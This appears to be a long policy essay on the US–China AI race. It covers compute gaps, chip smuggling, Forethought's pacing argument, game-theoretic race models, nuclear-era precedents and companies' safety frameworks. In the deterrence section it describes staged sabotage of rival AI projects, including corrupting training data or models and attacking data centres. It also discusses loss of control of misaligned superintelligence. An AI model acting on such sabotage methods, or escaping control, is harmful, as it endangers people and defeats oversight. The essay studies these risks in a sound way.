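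China's factories can't yet close this gap. According to City Journal, the US Commerce Department estimated that the state-backed manufacturer SMIC could make only 200,000 of Huawei's top AI chip, the Ascend 910C, while Nvidia's supplier planned to make more than ten million chips for 2026. Nvidia's H200, an older model that the US government has allowed into China under certain conditions, also has about 32% more processing power than the Huawei chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

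Chinese companies have made up some of the shortfall by smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. One clue is that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The records differ because Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, often Malaysia or Indonesia, while China lists the country where the server was made. Some of these servers are ordinary and legal, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips.

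Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. It also requires licences to export advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, for reasons beyond smuggling.

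*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December, compares a range of projections for the compute installed in the United States in 2030 with projections for all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute from American companies | 5 times | 3 times |
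| Washington enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects something in between, because American policy keeps changing direction. By its figures, controls matter less if China learns to make good chips in large numbers. That makes a long slowdown riskier than a short one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that SMIC will still be trying to catch up in 2027 and 2028, which the group expects to be the crucial period for AI. A slowdown that pushed this period into the 2030s would give SMIC more time to catch up.

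### Efficiency, copying and theft

Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues for tighter controls but acknowledges that Chinese companies have built competitive models with a fraction of the compute that American companies use. One method is to store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware. Kyle Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Moonshot designed one of its models this way from the start. But American companies can use the same methods, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

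Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a cheaper way to catch up. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government and American developers moved in November to block it, along with smuggling and overseas rental. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, an American slowdown would slow China too, because there would be less to copy. *America First*, an essay from August, raises the possibility that the United States could control the pace of AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model, but Kimi K3 makes that assumption risky.

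Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would help China more than distillation, because China would then have the model itself. That could close the whole gap at once, though China would still need compute to run the model widely. The risk of theft weakens the case for racing, because if the United States can't protect its lead, its research may also advance China's.

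### Forethought's case that America can afford to slow down

The most detailed answer to the fear of falling behind is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be safer and asks how much it would harm US national security. He defines pacing as holding research and development below full speed, for example by capping the compute it may use, while companies continue to deploy the AI they have. He concludes that the harm to national security looks acceptable because the main US advantage is its lead of several years in compute, rather than its lead of a few months in models.

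Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Chinese compute is less thinly spread among developers, so he estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. More compute allows more AI researchers and more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore estimates that, when the two sides' models are equally good, 3.5 times the compute makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

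On these figures, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast, and it would have 43% of its compute left for safety and security. It could give up some of its present lead to take precautions, then hold its position or pull ahead again.

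Parrack's second argument is that, even without faster research, the United States could run about nine times as many models as China if the two countries' models were equally good. It could use them as workers in the economy or as defenders against cyberattacks. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each country spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If three American companies each spent half a unit, the ratio would still be 15 to one.

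He also doubts that rushing saves as much time as it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect American models from spies, and they are not on course to keep out a determined state. The claim about setbacks is plausible but hard to verify, since a slower company might have had them too. The security benefit depends on companies using the extra time to improve security.

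### What would overturn it

The size of the compute gap matters most. The table below applies Parrack's reasoning to the range that Rhodium projects for 2030.

| National compute gap | Gap between leading companies | American research speed, compared with Chinese | Compute left for deployment, compared with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 5 times |
| 5 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 9 times |
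| 9 times (Parrack) | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 17 times |
| 17 times | 6.6 times | 2.6 times | 33 times |

*Worked out on the assumptions that the gap between companies changes in proportion to the national gap, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and that the United States matches a Chinese research effort using half of China's compute. Rhodium and Parrack measure compute somewhat differently.*

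If America's compute lead fell to three times, an American company would need about 86% of its compute to match its Chinese counterpart's research, leaving little for safety, although America could still deploy far more AI. The argument for slowing down is therefore stronger alongside effective export controls, and relaxing them would make it harder for the United States to slow down without falling behind.

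China might also pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs enough chips in one place for one developer to match the Americans, and that national totals don't matter. On Parrack's ratio, if the leading Chinese company now has less than 29% of China's compute, a project that used all of the country's compute would have more than the leading American company. Such a project would take chips away from the businesses that Beijing wants to adopt AI, but a government that believed winning would bring a decisive advantage might accept that. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030, which would make pooling harder.

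Another weak point is the assumption that progress will stay fairly smooth. Rhodium describes a dispute over full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. If reaching that stage first gives a lasting lead, a head start of a few months could matter more than having nine times the compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others see it as another step in ordinary development. Anthropic takes the threat more seriously and argues that the United States can slow down only if chip controls slow China as well.

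### What a Chinese lead would mean

Even a sudden advance by China would be disastrous only if its lead turned into power over others, and a slightly better model isn't enough to defeat an army. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

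Brose says the lead would grow, but the record so far is against him. American companies have been ahead for years and have used AI to build better AI, yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of them by copying, smuggling and inventing. Full self-improvement could change this, because a leader might advance too quickly for anyone to copy. But that would favour the United States, which has both the better models and more compute.

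If a lead did become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate every rival, a Chinese victory would be gravely dangerous. The Chinese government already censors and watches its own citizens, and superintelligence could make that control far more complete. An American victory would not be safe either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States, and that a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone whichever country built it. The relevant consequence is how much worse a Chinese launch would be than an American one, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

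### Past mistakes about a rival's progress

Parrack's plan also requires the United States to know roughly how fast China is moving, and governments have often misjudged their rivals' progress. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

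In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of the year because, he explained in a 1985 essay, he had joined only to deter Hitler. Hardly anyone else left. Nine months after the discovery, the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan, which was not close to having one either.

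Fear of a "missile gap" had a similar history. In early 1960 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in that year's presidential election. Satellite photographs helped the agencies correct their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers by September 1961, and the true number was probably about four. Kennedy's government nevertheless expanded the American missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces and had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970.

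In both cases, the programme outlasted its original justification. By the time the facts came out, the builders had money, staff and new reasons to continue. A government that starts a crash programme because of China should therefore decide in advance what evidence would lead it to stop.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows the opposite danger. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The Soviets were also working on a hydrogen bomb before President Truman ordered a full American effort in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a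 sign of weakness.

Anyone who relies on the German case has to explain why China today isn't more like Stalin's Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had seen two cities destroyed and had given the bomb top priority, whereas Beijing's published plans give priority to using AI. The Soviet case also counts against the idea that being first brings lasting control. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not dominate the Soviet Union, although its stockpile was small at first and superintelligence could be copied much faster than bombs.

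The United States has better evidence about China now than the Allies had about Germany. Researchers can test Chinese models within days of their release, and analysts can estimate chip supplies from factory output and trade records. A secret project would be harder to see, but it would probably need a large share of China's chips. If Chinese companies lost access to compute without explanation, or stopped releasing models but kept buying every chip they could get, the United States would have good reason to revise its view of China's intentions.

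## Whether a race is the right response to a rival

Even if such evidence showed that China was seeking superintelligence, it would not follow that the United States should race. Racing means making it the main aim of AI policy to reach superintelligence first, and putting caution second. The United States could instead move more slowly from a position of strength, as Parrack recommends, negotiate joint limits, or threaten to stop its rival's project.

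### The case for racing

The winner of such a race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of this advantage. With the lesser, a country could cripple an opponent's infrastructure but would still have to fear the opponent's nuclear missiles. The greater, a "strategic monopoly", would let it disarm even a nuclear power, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence.

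Countries recover from losing markets and even wars, but a dictatorship that won that much power might be impossible to remove. Past tyrannies have ended in military defeat, revolt or a struggle over succession. Superintelligent surveillance could prevent revolts against this one, and no foreign army could defeat it.

Advocates of racing also respond to the fear of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner suggests that a country could use part of its lead to work on safety. With a year's lead, it could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system, but with a two-week lead it could not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but set out another argument for it. If safety researchers make the most progress with the most capable systems, as Bostrom expects, slower AI development would also slow their work.

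In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also oppose a race, but one of their examples shows why a government might choose to race. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. Because the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it takes the smaller risk and builds.

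The example works because it treats domination as no better than extinction. Suppose instead that domination would be a quarter as bad, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back would then be as bad as a 6.5% chance of extinction, which is better than the 10% chance from building. But if China were 50% likely to go ahead, holding back would be as bad as a 16% chance of extinction, and the United States should build.

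### Cutting safety to win

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

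Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts safety until the extra risk cancels out the better chance of winning. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, they all settle on

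s = μ / (e · n)

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible capability. When μ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners gains less.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
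| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

*Chance of disaster, worked out from the model's formulas with μ at 1.*

These figures are useful for the pattern they show, not as forecasts. Hostility between teams makes a race more dangerous, and extra competitors usually do too. More surprisingly, knowing more can also increase the danger, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

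### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. Superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to match and could overcome nuclear deterrence. Improvement that fast would leave researchers little time to develop new safeguards, and a system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

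A rival that understood this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger: the rival doesn't realise what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival expects to win. In the first case, the rival isn't racing, so there is no need to beat it. In the second, the project's data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. In the third, the race is close, so nobody has a lead they could use to work on safety. Better protection against spies doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

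They conclude that the countries are in a trust game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. In a trust game, each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

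But the argument assumes these payoffs without justifying them. A government confident that it could win and keep control might value victory more than joint restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfect inspections would not stop it from racing.

### What a winner would gain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers of a mutual race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because being first may not bring domination.

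AI may improve through many small steps, none decisive by itself. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. A large lead is hard to keep because copying is easier than inventing. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies were at level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

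An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could give one country a large lead, but the explosion would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would win. Even a winner whose first system behaved well would face dangers such as misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy under their revised payoffs. This is true only in the narrow sense that a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country still does better by racing too. With these payoffs, it should therefore race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. If the payoff for racing alone were lowered to 2, the country should hold back whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge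 that extinction may be much worse than their tables imply, which would strengthen their case.

They are more convincing when they dispute the claim that a country can use its lead to make AI safer. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use unless developers can stop. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking while the United States pulls ahead, and on Washington choosing to use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little interest in using it that way.

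### When restraint serves a country's own interest

The payoffs so far are illustrations. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a moratorium is in a country's own interest. Two countries each choose to race or pause, and a safe win is worth 1. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
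- The winner's advantage, *W*, determines what the loser gets, which is 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is low when the stronger side is almost sure to win.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a winner that paused has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 conference survey. The figure is reasonable, but it is a judgement, because the share of researchers who are worried is not the probability of a catastrophe. The assumption of no risk after a pause favours pausing.

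| Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Both pause | *C* is so high that each country pauses whatever the other does |
| Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Only the leader pauses | The leader can probably win without racing, but the laggard can't |

Let *L* be a country's chance of losing if both make the same choice, *s* the safety of a racer (0.85), and B = (1 − s) / σ. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if

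C ≥ W · L · (1 − e^−B) / (1 − s) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ s · W · L · (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

In these two formulas, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the limits are about 1.6 and 8.9, and between them the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a country's chances.

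The outcome in which only the leader pauses is a problem for anyone who hopes that American restraint would calm China. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, the laggard can raise its own chance from 5% to 19% by racing alone. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, it will do so unless *C* is above about 3.9. There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a leader's restraint might still help.

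### A worked game

The trade-off is easier to see in a simpler game, which is an illustration and not one of the published models. Two equal rivals each choose to race or pause. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and each racer adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose *C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

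| What the two countries do | Payoff to the first country | If *C* is 1 | If *C* is 2.5 | If *C* is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.36 − 0.28C | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

*If both race, they avoid catastrophe 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), and each wins half of those times.*

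Racing is better than pausing if *C* is below about 2.3 when the rival pauses, or below about 2.8 when the rival races. Below 2.3, a country therefore does best by racing whatever its rival does, although both countries would be better off if both paused. Between 2.3 and 2.8, mutual restraint is stable only if each country trusts the other to pause. Above about 2.8, each country should pause whatever the other does.

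*C* may be easier to think about if we give extinction a score of 0 and victory a score of 100, then score life under the rival's domination. With a 15% risk from each racer, a government that scores domination below 70 should always race, and one that scores it above about 74 should always pause.

| Risk added by each racer | Race if *C* is below | Pause if *C* is above | Race if domination scores below | Pause if it scores above |
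|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 90 | 90.5 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.5 | 80 | 82 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 70 | 74 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 50 | 60 |

The case for racing is stronger here than its critics suggest. A government that considers domination half as good as victory should race at a 15% risk, and trust could restrain it only if each racer added at least 25%. Anyone who literally believed the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues recall, would score domination below zero and might race even at a 50% risk. But the game favours racing because it assumes that a lone racer is certain to win everything. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the limits on *C* would fall from 2.3 and 2.8 to about 1.3 and 1.7.

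In the worked game, every racer adds danger, so trust matters over a much narrower range than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where only the winner's risk counts. In their model, joining a race mostly replaces one careless winner with another and adds little danger, so a country needs a very high *C* before it will pause alone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, so both sides race however terrible it would be. That reasoning fails if one country's restraint would make a catastrophe less likely. Restraint probably would, since a project can cause a disaster without winning the race, though a project that has clearly lost may stop.

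### What the models leave out

None of these games covers how a country would know what its rival was doing. With *C* at 2.5 in the worked game, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause. That threshold is 85% if *C* is 2.4 and 24% if *C* is 2.7. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China could start building confidence by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become.

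Inspections alone can't prevent a race when *C* is below 2.3, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other had paused. A joint pause would also need a penalty for breaking it. With *C* at 1, a lone racer gains 0.2 by breaking the pause, so the penalty would have to exceed a fifth of the value of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous might count against sharing information, but the teams in their model make a single choice and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the companies can only end up racing. At middling risk they may race or hold back together, and at high risk they can only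 sustain restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where companies monitor each other imperfectly and the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does, and the result is a war of attrition.

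A joint pause is harder to sustain with more players. With three equal rivals in the worked game, each wins only a third of the time if all pause, so cheating is tempting until *C* reaches about 3.4. With five rivals, the threshold is 4.3.

Companies within a country also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies compete, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, so the results are illustrative. They still suggest that a government that wants to pause has to bind its own companies first.

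Finally, both countries in the worked game know the true value of *C*, which real governments do not. If one government believes *C* is 4 and the other believes it is 1, the first pauses and the second races. The second then wins 85% of the time, and both bear the risk. Two governments that both put *C* at 2.5 can also end up racing if each thinks the other puts it at 1. Roussel and colleagues argue from opinion polls, expert warnings and new safety institutes that concern about losing control is rising. Rising concern makes restraint more likely only if it happens in both countries and each can see it in the other.

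### How a race could lead to war

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would encourage governments to automate military decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that feared losing its missiles might even let AI decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions.

AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and a country may not know that a rival has already broken into its military networks. Two countries could go to war, each believing that it would probably win. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear force. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might still be quicker to use its nuclear weapons.

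The gravest danger is a preventive attack on a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt it would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine either country risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. AI's recent achievements have weakened the first reason, but the others still hold. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so.

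The risk would be much higher if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military force, although players don't face the consequences that real leaders do. Taiwan makes a crisis more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

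### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. They propose a stalemate in which any country that tried to gain a strategic monopoly would expect its rivals to disable its AI project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Schmidt, one of the three authors, favours a stalemate here, although he preferred betting on AI to constraining it when the danger was climate change.

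The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training data or its model. If that failed, open cyberattacks could shut down a data centre's cooling or power, and missiles would be a last resort. Burying data centres would offer some protection, but construction underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues believe sabotage is easy enough that this kind of deterrence already exists.

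*Superintelligence Strategy* favours deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, over a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities that a moratorium would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. The paper also opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI, which satellites could easily spot and China would have strong reason to attack. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

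Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence would stay stable. Better algorithms and chips will eventually allow developers to build dangerous systems without enormous data centres, leaving no obvious target to attack. Computer security may also improve until only missile strikes would work. Few cyberattacks have done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wartime. The threat deters only governments that know about it and believe it. A leader who misjudged what a rival would tolerate, or who wrongly suspected a secret training run, could start a nuclear crisis.

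Deterrence also depends on distinguishing an attempt at domination from normal progress, which is difficult when the same companies and chips also serve ordinary customers. Treating every new model as a threat would create constant reasons to attack, but if no single model counted as one, a country could advance in small steps without ever provoking a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell whether deterrence or the race would raise it more. At best, deterrence would give governments a few years to reach an agreement and researchers more time to make AI safe.

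## The claim that careful companies must build at the frontier

AI companies make their own version of the argument about rivals, saying that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so developers who take its dangers seriously should be among the leaders. When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, they wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

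Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need access to such models to solve them. It concluded that safety research needs an organisation that can work with frontier models (the most capable of their time) while still putting safety first.

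### The race to the top

Amodei also expects a careful leading company to change how its competitors behave, which he calls a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Competition for staff also puts pressure on other companies. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

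Mowshowitz likes this tactic but thinks candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice they don't care much about, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent.

Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field, though it can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This concession matters because a company that stayed a few months behind the frontier might keep much of its influence and accelerate the field less. Mowshowitz makes a similar point, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

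Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

### Whether the careful company makes the world safer

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk depends on how likely Anthropic is to build the first transformative system, how risky that system would be, and how risky a rival's would be. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a careful company. If a careful company joins the race, it has a one-in-three chance of building the first transformative system, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Otherwise a rival builds it, with a 20% risk. The total risk then falls to 16.7%.

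But an extra competitor also speeds up the field. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, as in several of Bostrom's examples, reaching transformative AI a year sooner raises the risk by about a ninth. The careful company then does more harm than good if it brings the date forward by more than about 1.7 years.

| Risk if the careful company gets there first | Risk if a rival does | Total risk before any speed-up | Speed-up that cancels the benefit |
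|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 18.3% | 10 months |
| 10% | 20% | 16.7% | 1.7 years |
| 15% | 16% | 15.7% | 2.3 years |
| 10% | 16% | 14.0% | 3.4 years |

*Illustrative figures. In the last two rows, rivals have copied some of the careful company's practices.*

The careful company's influence on rivals matters a great deal here because a rival is twice as likely to build transformative AI first. Cutting the rivals' risk from 20% to 16% lowers the total risk more than cutting the careful company's own risk from 15% to 10%.

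The history of chatbots gives some support to the idea that if one company holds back a system, another will release one, although in this case the other company, OpenAI, had itself begun as the careful alternative. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's decision delayed the public race by months at most.

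The same events suggest that a single company can speed up the others. Google had built chatbots but kept them from the public. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and in February 2023 the company announced a rival, Bard. Amodei had also contributed to the acceleration. Before he left OpenAI, he led research there that included GPT-3, the 2020 model that prompted much of the industry to build larger systems.

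When people act on the careful-company argument, they also tend to add competitors. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each group had reasons to distrust whoever was ahead.

Nobody has measured how much these companies have sped up AI development. Parekh, summarising Amodei's November essay, reports him as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped today, another company would probably reach the same point within months, which is much less than 1.7 years. That supports Anthropic's case, though the gap is small partly because the companies have spent years chasing each other. The total effect since 2021 could be larger.

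The best example of a practice that spread is the safety framework, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards each would require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Regulators might have found another model for these laws, but an academic or a campaign group seems unlikely to have had the same effect on competitors so quickly.

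The case for building frontier models to do safety research is weaker than it was in 2023. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators employee-like access, and anyone can download Chinese models that trail the frontier by months. Researchers can therefore study very capable systems without founding a company to build them. They still can't easily run experiments on how training shapes a frontier model, which require the developer's computing power and cooperation.

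### Competitors in the safety frameworks

A company that believes careless rivals would take its place has a reason to lower its own standards when those rivals lower theirs. All three leading developers have written some form of this reasoning into their frameworks.

| Framework | What the company said about less careful competitors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's recklessness |
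| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its own use of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It promises only its own company plan, and aims for stricter standards when confident that competitors meet them too |

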